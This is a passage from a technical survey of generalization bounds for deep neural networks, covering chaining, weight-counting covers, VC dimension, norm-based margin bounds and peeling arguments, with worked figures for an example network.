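Related work replaces the prior with an average over training sets. *Chaining Mutual Information and Tightening Generalization Bounds* (2018) applies chaining to bounds on the expected gap that use the mutual information between the training set and the learned predictor. The paper acknowledges two advantages of the Audibert–Bousquet bounds, which hold with high probability and exploit the variance of the predictors. *Chained Generalisation Bounds* (2022) extends the chaining approach to a PAC-Bayes bound, in which the reference distribution is again any fixed prior.

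In Li and Xu's multiscale bound, each network has its own integral and its own cutoff:

$$R(w)-\hat R(w)\le C\left(\inf_{0\le\alpha\le\sqrt2}\left\{\alpha+\frac1{\sqrt n}\int_\alpha^{\sqrt2}\sqrt{\ln\frac1{m_\varepsilon(w)}}\,d\varepsilon\right\}+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2\ln(2n)/\delta)}{n}}\right).$$

Here $C$ is an unspecified constant, and the distance between two networks is the square root of the sum of their mean squared differences in loss on the training set and on new data. A network with pointwise dimension $d/\varepsilon^2$ therefore gets the rate $\sqrt{d/n}$ even if other networks in the class are far more complex.

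Li and Xu test the sharpness of both their bounds on artificial classes. The first class has $d\le n$ equally likely inputs, and for every possible pattern of mistakes, some predictor makes exactly those mistakes. The largest gap, the one-shot complexity term and the multiscale one are all of order $\sqrt{d/n}$ on average, so neither bound can be improved in general by more than a constant factor. In the second class, every predictor is right on one common input, and with probability $q$ an input comes from a set of at least $8n$ rare ones, on which every pattern of mistakes occurs. A predictor that errs on exactly the rare inputs missing from the training set has a gap of about $q$, and the one-shot term is also of order $q$. But the multiscale term is of order $\sqrt q$, because it uses root-mean-square distance. Two predictors that disagree on all the rare inputs differ by 1 with probability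 $q$, so the distance between them is $\sqrt q$. With $q=n^{-1/4}$, the multiscale bound shrinks only as $n^{-1/8}$, while the true gap shrinks as $n^{-1/4}$.

Even on the first class, the match holds only for the worst predictor. The predictor that makes no mistakes has a gap of zero, but its multiscale complexity term is positive for every training set.

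## Bounding a deep network by counting its weights

The previous section covered sets of weight vectors, but a generalization bound needs a cover of networks, with distance measured by the difference in their scores. A small change to an early layer passes through every later layer before it reaches the scores, so we need to know how much those layers can amplify it.

### From covers of layers to a cover of networks

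Suppose that the spectral norm of each $W_l$ is at most $s_l$. We build the cover in four steps.

1. **Cover each layer.** The volume argument works for any norm, because doubling the radius of a ball in $h^2$ dimensions multiplies its volume by $2^{h^2}$ whichever norm defines the ball. So at most $(1+2s_l/\varepsilon_l)^{h^2}$ centres bring every allowed $W_l$ within spectral distance $\varepsilon_l$ of a centre.
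2. **Move one layer.** Replace $W_j$ by its nearest centre. The input to layer $j$ has length at most $B\prod_{i<j}s_i$, so the output of the layer changes by at most $\varepsilon_j$ times that. The ReLU function never increases a difference, and the later layers stretch it by at most $\prod_{i>j}s_i$. The scores therefore move by at most $\varepsilon_jB\prod_{i\ne j}s_i$.
3. **Move all the layers, one at a time.** The changes add up to at most $B\prod_i s_i\cdot\sum_j\varepsilon_j/s_j$.
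4. **Multiply the covers.** Choose $\varepsilon_l=s_l\,\varepsilon/(LB\prod_is_i)$, so that each layer contributes $\varepsilon/L$. A centre for the whole network is a choice of one centre per layer, so the sizes of the layer covers multiply and their logarithms add.

With $p=Lh^2$ this gives

$$\ln N(\varepsilon)\le p\,\ln\!\Big(1+\frac{2LB\prod_l s_l}{\varepsilon}\Big).$$

Graf, Zeng and colleagues (2022), in *On Measuring Excess Capacity in Neural Networks*, state the multiplication rule more generally, so that it also applies when a network adds the outputs of two parts. The errors then add and the sizes of the covers multiply. The same calculation therefore works for residual networks, which add the input of a block of layers to its output.

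To get a bound on the test error, take $\varepsilon=\gamma/4$. The margins of a network and its nearest centre then differ by at most $\gamma/2$. If the network errs on a new input, its centre has margin at most $\gamma/2$ there, and if the centre has margin at most $\gamma/2$ on a training example, the network has margin at most $\gamma$. Applying the finite-class bound to the centres, and writing $\kappa=B\prod_l\|W_l\|_2/\gamma$, we get

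$$R(w)\le\hat R_\gamma(w)+\sqrt{\frac{p\,\ln(1+8L\kappa)+\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}} .$$

(The limits $s_l$ have to be fixed before training. A union bound over a list of values for $\kappa$ deals with this at a cost of a few nats, as it did for the prior width $\tau$.)

The example network has $\kappa=10$ and $L=5$, so each weight contributes $\ln 401\approx6.0$ nats, for a total of 30 million nats across the network. The bound on the gap is 15.8.

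The bound depends only weakly on the norms. If we double the spectral norm of all five layers, $\kappa$ rises 32-fold, but the bound rises only from 15.8 to 19.9. Depth has a larger effect. If every layer has spectral norm $s$, then $\ln\prod_ls_l=L\ln s$, and each weight's contribution includes the amplification of all the layers. This is where the usual shorthand $\sqrt{pL/n}$ for size-based bounds comes from. For the example network it is about 20, ignoring logarithmic factors.

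Mao and Xu (2026), in *Do Neural Networks Really Beat the Curse of Dimensionality?*, interpret the entropy, measured in base 2, as the number of bits needed to store any member of the class to precision $\varepsilon$. The example network needs 8.6 bits per weight, or 43 million bits in total. For the bound to fall below 1, the total would have to be under $2n$ nats, which is about 173,000 bits, or 0.035 bits per weight.

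The number of weights alone does not determine this total. Mao and Xu point to the functions $\theta_1\cos(\theta_2\cos(\lfloor\theta_3x\rfloor))$, where the brackets round down. These functions have three parameters and can approximate any continuous function on $[0,1]$ to any accuracy, because the parameters' digits can hold unlimited information.

### What happens without a limit on the weights

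If the norms are unlimited, the cover above is infinite. ReLU networks still have a finite VC dimension, though. Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues (2017), in *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks*, prove that the largest VC dimension $d$ of a ReLU network with $p$ weights and $L$ layers satisfies

$$c\,pL\log(p/L)\;\le\; d\;\le\; C\,pL\log p$$

for some constants $c$ and $C$, provided that $p$ is large enough compared with $L$.

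For the upper bound, fix $m$ inputs and ask how many different ways the network can classify them as its weights vary. On any region of weight space where no unit switches between on and off for any of the $m$ inputs, the output is a polynomial in the weights. A classical lemma limits the number of sign patterns of $m$ polynomials of degree $r$ in $k$ variables to $2(2emr/k)^k$. Bartlett and colleagues apply it layer by layer. The input to a unit in layer $i$ is a polynomial of degree at most $i$ in all the weights of layers 1 to $i$, so that layer splits each region into at most

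$$2\Big(\frac{2emhi}{P_i}\Big)^{P_i}$$

pieces, where $P_i$ is the number of weights in layers 1 to $i$. The exponents add up to $\sum_iP_i$. A weight in the first layer is in all $L$ terms of this sum and a weight in the last layer is in only one. Bartlett and colleagues call $\sum_iP_i/p$ the effective depth, which is 3 for the example network. Their explicit bound on the VC dimension is then roughly 300 million for a two-class network of this size, 5,000 times the number of training examples.

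The factor $L$ disappears if each unit outputs only 0 or 1. Within a region, each layer's outputs are then constant, so the next layer's outputs depend only on that next layer's weights. The VC dimension of such networks is of order $p\log p$ at any depth.

For ReLU networks, the lower bound shows that depth adds capacity. Bartlett and colleagues construct a network that stores labels in the binary digits of its weights. The network stores $q$ numbers with $m$ digits each, and the input specifies one number and one digit position. The first layer selects the number. Each block of five layers then strips off its leading $r$ digits, using about $(r+11)2^r$ weights, and passes on the rest. The last layers output the requested digit. Since we can choose the digits freely, the network can label $qm$ inputs in every possible way. A deeper network can read more digits from each weight, so $m$ can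 be of order $L\log(p/L)$. Taking $q$ of order $p$ then gives the lower bound.

These networks need functions with slopes of about $2^m$ to tell apart numbers that differ only in the last digit. Their spectral norms are therefore very large, and a tiny change in a weight alters the labels. The covering bound accounts for this sensitivity through the term $\ln\prod_ls_l$, which is large for these networks. But if $\kappa$ is held fixed, depth enters the log covering number per weight only through $\ln L$. A bound that holds for every ReLU network of a given size therefore cannot avoid the factor $L$, but a bound for networks that amplify little may drop it.

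### Lower bounds on the cover itself

A cover built by rounding weights could be wasteful, because many weight vectors might compute nearly the same function. Ou and Bölcskei (2024), in *Covering Numbers for Deep ReLU Networks with Applications to Function Approximation*, show that for the whole class the waste is at most a constant factor. They consider networks of width at most $h$ and depth at most $L$, with one output, inputs in $[0,1]^d$, and weights of absolute value at most $\omega\ge1$. For $0<\varepsilon<1/2$,

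$$\ln N(\varepsilon)\;\asymp\;h^2L\,\Big[L\ln\big((h+1)\,\omega\big)+\ln\frac1\varepsilon\Big],$$

where $\asymp$ means that the two sides agree up to constant factors. The upper bound always holds and the lower bound requires $h$ and $L$ to be at least 60. A matrix with entries up to $\omega$ can have a spectral norm of $h\omega$, so the first term in the brackets is the logarithm of the norm product again.

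For the lower bound, Ou and Bölcskei use half of the layers to build piecewise linear functions of a single input, with about $h^2L$ breakpoints at freely chosen heights. The remaining layers multiply the function by a factor exponential in $L$. Counting the heights in steps of $\varepsilon$ gives about $L\ln(h\omega)+\ln(1/\varepsilon)$ nats per breakpoint. The result describes only scaling, since the proof's constants are 30 for the upper bound and about $10^{-8}$ for the lower bound.

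Clipping the outputs does not remove the factor $L$ from the known upper bounds. For networks with unbounded weights and outputs clipped to $[-1,1]$, Ou and Bölcskei use the VC result to bound the entropy by a constant times $h^2L^2\ln(hL)\ln(1/\varepsilon)$.

Restricting the weights helps more. If at most $k$ weights are nonzero, $\min\{k,h^2L\}$ replaces $h^2L$ in front of the logarithm, and the lower bound matches up to a logarithmic factor. If every weight is a binary number with about $b$ bits, the entropy is of order

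$$h^2L\cdot\min\Big\{b,\;L\ln\big((h+1)\,\omega\big)+\ln\frac1\varepsilon\Big\}.$$

As the precision gets finer, the entropy first grows as it would if the weights were real numbers, then stops growing because there are only finitely many networks.

### Symmetries of the hidden units

Reordering the units of a hidden layer, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, leaves the function unchanged, so the cover needs only one of the $h!$ orderings of a layer of width $h$. *Exploring the Complexity of Deep Neural Networks through Functional Equivalence* (Shen, 2023) uses this to divide the covering number by the product of the factorials of the hidden widths. Shen keeps only the weight vectors whose biases (constants added to each unit's input) are in descending order within each layer. For networks without biases, we can sort the units by their first incoming weight.

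The factor reduces the bound only slightly, because the bound depends on its logarithm. For a single layer of 128 units, the factor is $128!$, or about $10^{215}$, but its logarithm is only 496 nats, while a 128 by 128 weight matrix at 6 nats per weight contributes about 98,000. In general, the reduction is about $h\ln h$ per layer of width $h$, out of a total proportional to $h^2$, so it matters less as the network gets wider. For the four hidden layers of the example network, the reduction is 23,600 nats out of 30 million, or 0.08%. Shen concedes that the improved bounds still scale with the number of parameters and can be vacuous.

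ReLU networks have another symmetry, since multiplying a unit's incoming weights by a positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number leaves the function unchanged. This removes at most one dimension per hidden unit, or 4,000 of the 5 million. Ou and Bölcskei's lower bound applies to the set of functions rather than the set of weight vectors, so for large $h$ and $L$, accounting for all symmetries together can improve the bound by at most a constant factor.

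The table applies the finite-class bound to variants of the example network. For the sparse variant, choosing which weights are nonzero adds at most $k\ln(ep/k)$ nats to the log of the class size.

| Variant | Cost (nats) | Bound on the gap |
|---|---|---|
| All weights, $\kappa=10$ | 29,970,000 | 15.8 |
| The same, one ordering of units per layer | 29,946,000 | 15.8 |
| 8 bits per weight, any norms | 27,700,000 | 15.2 |
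| 1 bit per weight, any norms | 3,470,000 | 5.4 |
| 1% of the weights nonzero, $\kappa=10$ | 580,000 | 2.2 |

Only about 9,000 of the 5 million weights could be nonzero if the bound is to fall below 1. (Some nonvacuous bounds do come from counting a compressed version of a trained network.)

### Convolutional networks

A convolutional layer applies the same small filters at every position of an image, so its full weight matrix contains many copies of a few numbers. We need to cover each number only once. Lin and Zhang show that a layer with $c$ filters of $r$ weights each, applied at $m$ positions, has a metric entropy of at most

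$$cr\,\ln\Big(1+\frac{2a\sqrt m\,\|Z\|_F}{\varepsilon}\Big),$$

where $a$ limits the Frobenius norm of the filters and $Z$ is the matrix of inputs to the layer. Take 64 filters of size 3 by 3 on a 32 by 32 image with 64 channels. The layer has 36,864 weights, and its full matrix has 4.3 billion entries. The sharing adds only a factor $\sqrt m=32$ inside the logarithm, or at most 3.5 nats per weight. Graf and colleagues remove even this factor, but their count has a larger constant in front of the logarithm, so it is not smaller at fine precision.

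Lin and Zhang then replace $\ln(1+x)$ by the larger $\sqrt x$ to simplify the sum over layers. This loosens the bound considerably, because it now depends on the fourth root of the product of the spectral norms instead of the logarithm. If every layer has spectral norm 2, the bound grows as $2^{L/4}$. For the example network, the bound is about 38 before constants.

Long and Sedghi (2019), in *Generalization bounds for deep convolutional neural networks*, keep the logarithm and measure the weights from their starting point. They assume inputs of length at most 1 and initial layers of spectral norm 1. Let $D$ be the sum over layers of the spectral distance between the trained and the initial matrix. A layer that has moved by $D_l$ has norm at most $1+D_l$, and $\prod_l(1+D_l)\le e^D$, so the logarithm of the norm product is at most $D$. For $D\ge5$ the gap is at most a constant times

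$$\sqrt{\frac{p\,(D+\ln(1/\gamma))+\ln(1/\delta)}{n}},$$

where $p$ counts shared weights once. The size of the image does not appear. If every layer moves by a similar amount, $D$ is proportional to $L$, which brings back $\sqrt{pL/n}$.

*Norm-based generalisation bounds for multi-class convolutional neural networks* (2019) objects that a bound of this kind still scales with the number of parameters when the weights are arbitrarily close to their initial values. This is true of the formula above, but for $D<5$ Long and Sedghi also prove a bound proportional to $(D/\gamma)\sqrt{p/n}$, which vanishes as $D$ goes to zero. In the example network $\sqrt{p/n}\approx9$, so even with a constant of 1, $D/\gamma$ would have to be below about 0.11 for this bound to be less than 1.

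### When counting wins and when it fails

Counting weights works best when a network has few weights and large norms. Long and Sedghi compare their bound with an earlier norm-based one on a network with $c$ channels. Each layer starts as the identity, and its filter entries all shift by the same small amount, which gives the layer a spectral norm of $1+c$. Their bound grows linearly with the depth $L$, while the norm-based bound grows as $(c+1)^L$.

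Graf and colleagues give the point where the counting and norm-based bounds cross for a single layer. Let $t$ be the size of the inputs times a (2,1)-type norm of the weights, divided by $\varepsilon$. Up to rounding, the entropy is at most $2p\ln(1+t^2)$ by counting and at most $t^2\ln(2p)$ by a cover based on norms. The two bounds are equal near $t^2=2p$. For one layer of the example network, at the precision we used above, $t$ is 20,000, so $t^2$ is 400 million and $2p$ is 2 million. The counting bound is smaller there by a factor of about 150, but the norm-based bound is smaller at precisions more than 14 times coarser.

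Counting weights gives a vacuous bound for large networks. With $n=60{,}000$, $L=5$ and $\kappa=10$, the bound is below 1 only for networks with fewer than about 20,000 weights. Doubling the width of a large network doubles the bound, although wider networks often generalize better in practice.

With more training data of the same kind, the bound would be smaller but would still hardly distinguish a network that learned from one that memorized. Suppose a five-layer architecture can fit random labels in ten classes with $\kappa=1{,}000$ and true labels with $\kappa=10$, both at zero margin loss. As in the experiment of Zhang and colleagues, the bound must be at least 0.90 on the random labels. The two bounds differ only in the logarithm, so the bound on the true labels is at least $0.90\times\sqrt{6.0/10.6}\approx0.68$, regardless of the number of weights. The Inception network of Zhang and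 colleagues had a gap of 0.14 on true labels.

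## Bounding a deep network by the norms of its layers

Counting bounds grow with the number of weights, including weights so small that they hardly affect the output. Norm-based bounds depend instead on the norms of the weight matrices. *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks* (Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky, 2017) proves the best-known bound of this kind. Like the counting proof, its proof covers one layer at a time and tracks how the error grows through the later layers, but it covers each layer by random sampling, which almost removes the covering number's dependence on dimension.

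### Covering one layer by sampling its connections

Let $X$ be the matrix whose rows are the $n$ training inputs. A layer with weight matrix $W$ maps $X$ to $XW^\top$, which has one row per example and one column per unit. We only need to cover these outputs, because Rademacher complexity depends only on the network's values on the training examples. The distance between two output matrices is the Frobenius norm of their difference.

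The matrix $XW^\top$ is a sum with one term for each connection. The connection from input coordinate $i$ to unit $j$ adds the $i$-th column of $X$, multiplied by the weight $W_{ji}$, to column $j$ of the output. We can write this term as a positive coefficient times a block of norm 1. The coefficient is $|W_{ji}|$ times the length of the $i$-th column of $X$. There are only $2h^2$ possible blocks, one for each connection and sign. Applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality to each unit shows that the coefficients add up to at most

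$$A=b\,\|X\|_F,\qquad\text{where } b \text{ is a limit on } \|W^\top\|_{2,1}.$$

The next step is an argument by Maurey, now called Maurey sparsification. Draw $k$ blocks at random, each with probability proportional to its coefficient, and multiply their average by $A$. (If the coefficients add up to less than $A$, pairs of opposite blocks make up the difference.) The expected result is exactly $XW^\top$, and the expected squared error is at most $A^2/k$, because every block has norm 1. Some draw must do at least as well as the average, so $k=\lceil A^2/\varepsilon^2\rceil$ blocks suffice for an error of $\varepsilon$. There are at most $(2h^2)^k$ possible draws, and therefore

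$$\ln N(\varepsilon)\le\left\lceil\frac{b^2\|X\|_F^2}{\varepsilon^2}\right\rceil\ln(2h^2).$$

Each centre is a layer with at most $k$ active connections. The dimension appears only inside a logarithm, but the precision is now outside it, so halving the error makes the log covering number four times as large.

In the first layer of the example network, $b$ is 100 times the spectral norm $s$. For a root-mean-square error of half of $sB$, the longest output the layer can produce, 40,000 connections suffice, and the log of the sampling cover's size is 580,000 nats, compared with 1.6 million from the volume argument. For an error of a tenth of $sB$, the sampling cover takes a million connections and its log size is 14.5 million nats, while the volume argument gives only 3.0 million. The two log sizes are equal at an error of about a quarter of $sB$.

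### From one layer to the whole network

Suppose each layer satisfies $\|W_l\|_2\le s_l$ and $\|W_l^\top-M_l^\top\|_{2,1}\le b_l$. We choose the reference matrices $M_l$ before seeing the data, and they can all be zero. We first cover the possible outputs of layer 1 on the training set. For each centre, we apply the ReLU function and cover the possible outputs of layer 2 on the result, and so on. The centres for a layer therefore depend on the centres chosen before it, but the sizes of the covers still multiply.

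Let $X_l$ be the true output of layer $l$ on the training set, $\hat X_l$ its approximation, and $\varepsilon_l$ the error we allow when covering that layer. Replacing the input and then the matrix gives

$$\|X_l-\hat X_l\|_F\le s_l\,\|X_{l-1}-\hat X_{l-1}\|_F+\varepsilon_l .$$

Layer $l$ therefore adds $\eta_l=\varepsilon_l\prod_{i>l}s_i$ to the final error. Its input has Frobenius norm at most $\sqrt n\,B\prod_{i<l}s_i$, so covering it costs

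$$\frac{c_l^2}{\eta_l^2}\,\ln(2h^2)\ \text{ nats},\qquad c_l=\sqrt n\,B\Big(\prod_i s_i\Big)\frac{b_l}{s_l}.$$

We now want to split a total error $\varepsilon=\sum_l\eta_l$ among the layers as cheaply as possible. At the minimum, moving a little error from one layer to another changes nothing, so $c_l^2/\eta_l^3$ is the same for every layer. This means that $\eta_l$ is proportional to $c_l^{2/3}$, and the total cost is $\big(\sum_lc_l^{2/3}\big)^3\ln(2h^2)/\varepsilon^2$. If we measure distance by the root-mean-square difference over the examples, $n$ cancels:

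$$\ln N(\varepsilon)\le\frac{B^2\prod_ls_l^2\,\ln(2h^2)}{\varepsilon^2}\left(\sum_{l=1}^L\Big(\frac{b_l}{s_l}\Big)^{2/3}\right)^{3}.$$

The entropy has the form $d/\varepsilon^2$, for which Dudley's integral gives a complexity of $\sqrt{d/n}$ times a logarithm. The square root turns the exponent 3 into $3/2$. Each loss changes by at most $2/\gamma$ times the change in the scores, so with $\kappa=B\prod_ls_l/\gamma$ the bound is

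$$R(w)\le\hat R_\gamma(w)+\frac8n+\frac{72\,\ln(2h)\ln n}{\sqrt n}\;\kappa\left(\sum_{l=1}^L\Big(\frac{b_l}{s_l}\Big)^{2/3}\right)^{3/2}+3\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}} .$$

This holds for limits fixed in advance. To cover every network and margin at once, Bartlett and colleagues apply a union bound over a grid of limits, which doubles the constant 72 and adds some smaller terms. People usually quote the main term without constants and logarithms:

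$$\frac{\kappa}{\sqrt n}\left(\sum_{l=1}^L\Big(\frac{\|W_l^\top-M_l^\top\|_{2,1}}{\|W_l\|_2}\Big)^{2/3}\right)^{3/2}.$$

With $M_l=0$, every ratio in the example network is 100, so the sum contributes $5^{3/2}\times100\approx1{,}118$. The bound is about 46 without the constants and logarithms, and about 275,000 with them.

### How the bound depends on depth, width and norm

The norm-based bound is proportional to $\kappa$, whereas the counting bound depends on its logarithm. Doubling the spectral and (2,1) norms of all five layers multiplies the norm-based bound by 32 but raises the counting bound by only about a quarter.

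Depth also enters through the sum. Without reference matrices, each ratio is at least 1, so the main term is at least $\kappa\sqrt{L^3/n}$, as Golowich, Rakhlin and Shamir observe in *Size-Independent Sample Complexity of Neural Networks* (2017). Even with $\kappa=1$, this lower bound reaches 1 at $L=n^{1/3}$, or about 39 layers for $n=60{,}000$.

Reference matrices can lower this floor. The identity matrix is a sensible choice for a residual network, and the initial weights are another option. If training moved each layer of the example network only a tenth of the layer's (2,1) norm away from its reference, measured in the same norm, the bound would fall from 46 to 4.6. The product of spectral norms would stay the same, because it uses the full weight matrices.

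Width appears explicitly only in the logarithm, but the (2,1) norm can also depend on it. It ranges from $\|W_l\|_F$, when a single unit has all the weight, to $\sqrt h\,\|W_l\|_F$, when all the rows have the same length. In a dense layer of stable rank $r$, the ratio is therefore about $\sqrt{hr}$, and the main term becomes

$$\kappa\sqrt{\frac{L^3hr}{n}} .$$

If only ten units in each layer of the example network were active, the ratio would be 10 instead of 100 and the bound would again be 4.6. With dense layers and a fixed stable rank, quadrupling the width doubles this bound and quadruples the counting bound. Ignoring logarithms, the norm-based bound is smaller than the counting bound only when $h>\kappa^2L^2r$, which here means a width above 25,000.

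Bartlett and colleagues note that if Frobenius norms replace the (2,1) norms, which would make the bound look less sensitive to width, the matrix cover gains a factor of the dimension, even when $X$ is the identity matrix. The PAC-Bayes bound of Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and Srebro uses Frobenius norms, but it has an explicit factor of $\sqrt h$ and, up to logarithms, is never smaller than the bound with (2,1) norms.

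### Lower bounds

Any bound on the Rademacher complexity of the scores in terms of the layers' spectral norms must depend on their product. To prove this, Bartlett and colleagues build a ReLU network that computes a given linear function $x\mapsto\langle a,x\rangle$ with $\|a\|\le r$. The first layer computes $\langle a,x\rangle$ and its negative, and the ReLU function keeps whichever is positive. The middle layers pass both numbers on, and the last layer subtracts one from the other. The product of the spectral norms is at most $2r$, so the class of networks within this limit contains every such linear function. If all inputs have length $B$, the Rademacher complexity of the class is therefore at least a constant times $rB/\sqrt n$.

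The bound depends on the product of the layers' norms. The norm of the product of the weight matrices would not work in its place, because that product can be zero while the network, which applies a ReLU between the matrices, still computes a nonzero function.

The lower bound is consistent with the counting bound, which grows only with $\ln\kappa$. The lower bound applies to the scores, which can be arbitrarily large, while the counting bound applies to a loss between 0 and 1 and also depends on the number of weights.

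The proof gives no lower bound for the sum of ratios, so that part of the theorem may be loose. Some extra term is still necessary. Golowich and colleagues prove that if we limit only the spectral norms, the complexity can be as large as a constant times $\sqrt{h/n}\,B\prod_ls_l$, so a bound that uses spectral norms alone must grow with the width.

### Peeling off one layer at a time

We can also bound the Rademacher complexity directly, without a cover. *Norm-Based Capacity Control in Neural Networks* (Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro, 2015) does this with an argument called peeling, for networks $f$ with a single output and a weight matrix of Frobenius norm at most $F_l$ in each layer $l$. The Rademacher complexity is the average, over random signs $\xi_1,\dots,\xi_n$, of the largest value of $\frac1n\sum_i\xi_if(x_i)$ among these networks.

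1. **Remove the last weight vector.** For given lower layers, the best choice points in the same direction as the signed sum of the last hidden layer's outputs. The result is $F_L$ times the length of that sum.
2. **Reduce a hidden layer to one unit.** The squared length of the signed sum is a weighted average over the units, with each unit weighted by its squared row norm. It is largest when a single unit has the whole norm $F_l$, so the width drops out.
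3. **Remove the ReLU function.** This costs a factor of 2, because the signed sum can be large in either direction.

Repeating the last two steps down to the inputs leaves the signed sum of the inputs, which has an average length of at most $B\sqrt n$. Up to a constant, this gives

$$\mathfrak R\le 2^{L-1}\,\frac{B\prod_lF_l}{\sqrt n}.$$

Neyshabur and colleagues generalize the Frobenius norm by taking the $\ell_p$ norm of the weights into each unit and then the $\ell_q$ norm over the units. Their bound does not depend on width when $1/p+1/q\ge1$, so the Frobenius norm, with $p=q=2$, is a borderline case. When the sum is below 1, we can replace a unit by $h$ copies and average them, which leaves the function unchanged but shrinks the norm. Networks of depth three or more can then fit any labels on arbitrarily many points with an arbitrarily small norm.

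The factor $2^{L-1}$ is an artefact of the proof. A chain with one unit per layer and positive weights after the first layer computes the same functions at every depth, those of a single ReLU unit with a rescaled weight vector. Its complexity depends only on the product of the norms, yet the bound doubles with each extra layer even when that product is fixed.

Golowich and colleagues replace the factor by $\sqrt L$. Instead of bounding the average of the largest signed sum $Z$ directly, they use the inequality

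$$\mathbb E\,Z\le\frac1\lambda\ln\mathbb E\,e^{\lambda Z}$$

and peel inside the exponential. Each layer still costs a factor of 2, but the factors are now inside the logarithm, where they add up to at most $L\ln2$. Write $F=\prod_lF_l$. What remains is $F$ times the length of the signed sum of the inputs, which has mean at most $FB\sqrt n$ and rarely strays far from it. So

$$\mathbb E\,Z\le\frac{L\ln2}{\lambda}+FB\sqrt n+\frac{\lambda F^2B^2n}{2}.$$

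Choosing the best $\lambda$ and dividing by $n$ gives

$$\mathfrak R\le\frac{BF}{\sqrt n}\Big(\sqrt{2L\ln2}+1\Big).$$

For the example network, the product of Frobenius norms is $10^{5/2}\approx316$ times the product of spectral norms. Without constants, the bound is about 29. With them it is about 94, far less than the 275,000 of the covering proof. (The theorem applies to a single output, so for a network with several classes these figures are only comparisons.)

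*On Size-Independent Sample Complexity of ReLU Networks* (2023) refines the result further by replacing the $L$ under the square root with a sum of one term per layer, each at most 1. If the terms shrink quickly enough, the sum stays bounded however deep the network is.

### What the Frobenius product hides

The formula of Golowich and colleagues doesn't depend explicitly on width and has only a $\sqrt L$ factor for depth, but its product of Frobenius norms can still be exponential in depth. *Generalization Bounds for Rank-sparse Neural Networks* (Ledent, Alves and Lei, 2025) gives the example of layers with spectral norm 1 and $r$ equal singular values. Each Frobenius norm is then $\sqrt r$, and the number of examples needed under the bound grows as $r^L$.

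The table leaves out constants and logarithms and keeps $\kappa=10$, a stable rank of 10 and $n=60{,}000$.

| Bound on the gap | $L=5$, $h=1{,}000$ | $L=10$, $h=1{,}000$ | $L=5$, $h=4{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting weights, $\sqrt{p/n}$ | 9.1 | 12.9 | 36.5 |
| Spectral and (2,1) norms, $\kappa\sqrt{L^3hr/n}$ | 46 | 129 | 91 |
| Peeling, $2^{L-1}\kappa\sqrt{r^L/n}$ | 207 | 2,090,000 | 207 |
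| Peeling inside the exponential, $\kappa\sqrt{Lr^L/n}$ | 29 | 12,900 | 29 |

Of the two main norm-based bounds, the Frobenius-product bound is smaller than the spectral bound only for shallow or very wide networks. At a width of 1,000, the spectral bound becomes smaller at six layers, where it is 60 and the Frobenius bound is 100.

Part of the exponential growth with depth is unavoidable if we limit only the sum of the squared weights, as weight decay does. Neyshabur and colleagues show that a two-layer network with one hidden unit per point can fit any labels on the $m=2^D$ points with coordinates $\pm1$ in $D$ dimensions. Its product of Frobenius norms is $m\sqrt D$, and adding layers that pass the output on leaves the product unchanged. A deep network with a norm product of $F$ can therefore fit about $F$ arbitrary labels, up to logarithms. If each of $L$ layers has Frobenius norm 2,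 the sum of squares is only $4L$, but the product is $2^L$, so the network can fit roughly $2^L$ labels.

The result also changes with the choice of norm. Suppose that $K$ is the product of the layers' largest row sums of absolute weights, and that no input coordinate exceeds $B_\infty$ in size. Maiale, Trofimova and De Marinis (2025), in *Approximation bounds for norm constrained deep neural networks*, state the corresponding peeling bound with its constants:

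$$\mathfrak R\le\frac{B_\infty K}{\sqrt n}\sqrt{2(L+\ln d)},$$

where $d$ is the number of input coordinates. For ReLU networks they also prove a lower bound of $Ks/(2\sqrt{2n})$, where $s$ is the largest root-mean-square value of any coordinate over the examples. If every coordinate of the inputs is about as large as $B_\infty$, the two differ by only a constant times $\sqrt{L+\ln d}$.

If the weights in each row of the example network are equal in size, $K$ is also 316 times the product of spectral norms. For inputs with 1,000 coordinates of equal size, $B_\infty$ is $B/\sqrt{1{,}000}$, and the bound is then about 1.4, ignoring constants, the smallest so far. For inputs with a single nonzero coordinate, the bound is about 45.

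### Removing depth altogether

Golowich and colleagues also prove a bound with no explicit depth. Let $\Gamma$ be a lower limit on the product of spectral norms. Up to logarithms,

$$\mathfrak R\lesssim BF\cdot\min\left\{\sqrt{\frac{\ln(F/\Gamma)}{\sqrt n}},\ \sqrt{\frac Ln}\right\}.$$

If $F/\Gamma$ is bounded and the network is deep, some early layer must have nearly equal Frobenius and spectral norms. Such a layer is close to a matrix of rank one, which reduces its input to a single number. The later layers compute a function of that number alone, with bounded slope. So a shallow network followed by a simple function of one variable approximates the whole network, and the number of later layers no longer matters.

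The depth-free bound has a slower rate, since the first term in the minimum shrinks only as $n^{-1/4}$. A similar treatment of the spectral and (2,1) bound gives a rate of $n^{-1/5}$ at best. For the example network, the first term would give about 485 instead of 29. If $F/\Gamma$ stayed at 316, the first term would be smaller only beyond about 1,400 layers. If every layer has stable rank 10, $\ln(F/\Gamma)$ grows in proportion to $L$ and the first term is never smaller at this sample size. The depth-free bound is therefore useful only for very deep networks in which nearly all layers are close to rank one. Golowich and colleagues call the assumption of bounded norm products quite restrictive in practice.

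*Initialization-Dependent Sample Complexity of Linear Predictors and Neural Networks* (2023) obtains a bound that does not explicitly depend on width, using a Frobenius norm only for the first layer and spectral norms for the rest. For the basic case on which this result builds, the paper proves that about $2^{R^2/\varepsilon^2}$ examples, up to logarithms in the exponent, are both sufficient and necessary for a norm limit of $R$ and an accuracy of $\varepsilon$. With $R=1$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, this is about $10^{30}$ examples.

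### Depth without amplification

These bounds leave open whether depth makes a network more complex by itself, or only because each layer can amplify its input. Nakhleh and Nowak (2026), in *Deep Neural Variation Spaces*, separate the two effects. For ReLU networks, they use the path norm, which multiplies the absolute weights along each path from input to output and sums the products over all paths. The norm of a function is the smallest path norm among networks of any width that represent it. Multiplying each of the $L$ layers by $a$ multiplies both the function and its norm by $a^L$, but multiplies the sum of squared weights by only $a^2$. Limiting the norm therefore limits amplification across layers, which weight decay does not.

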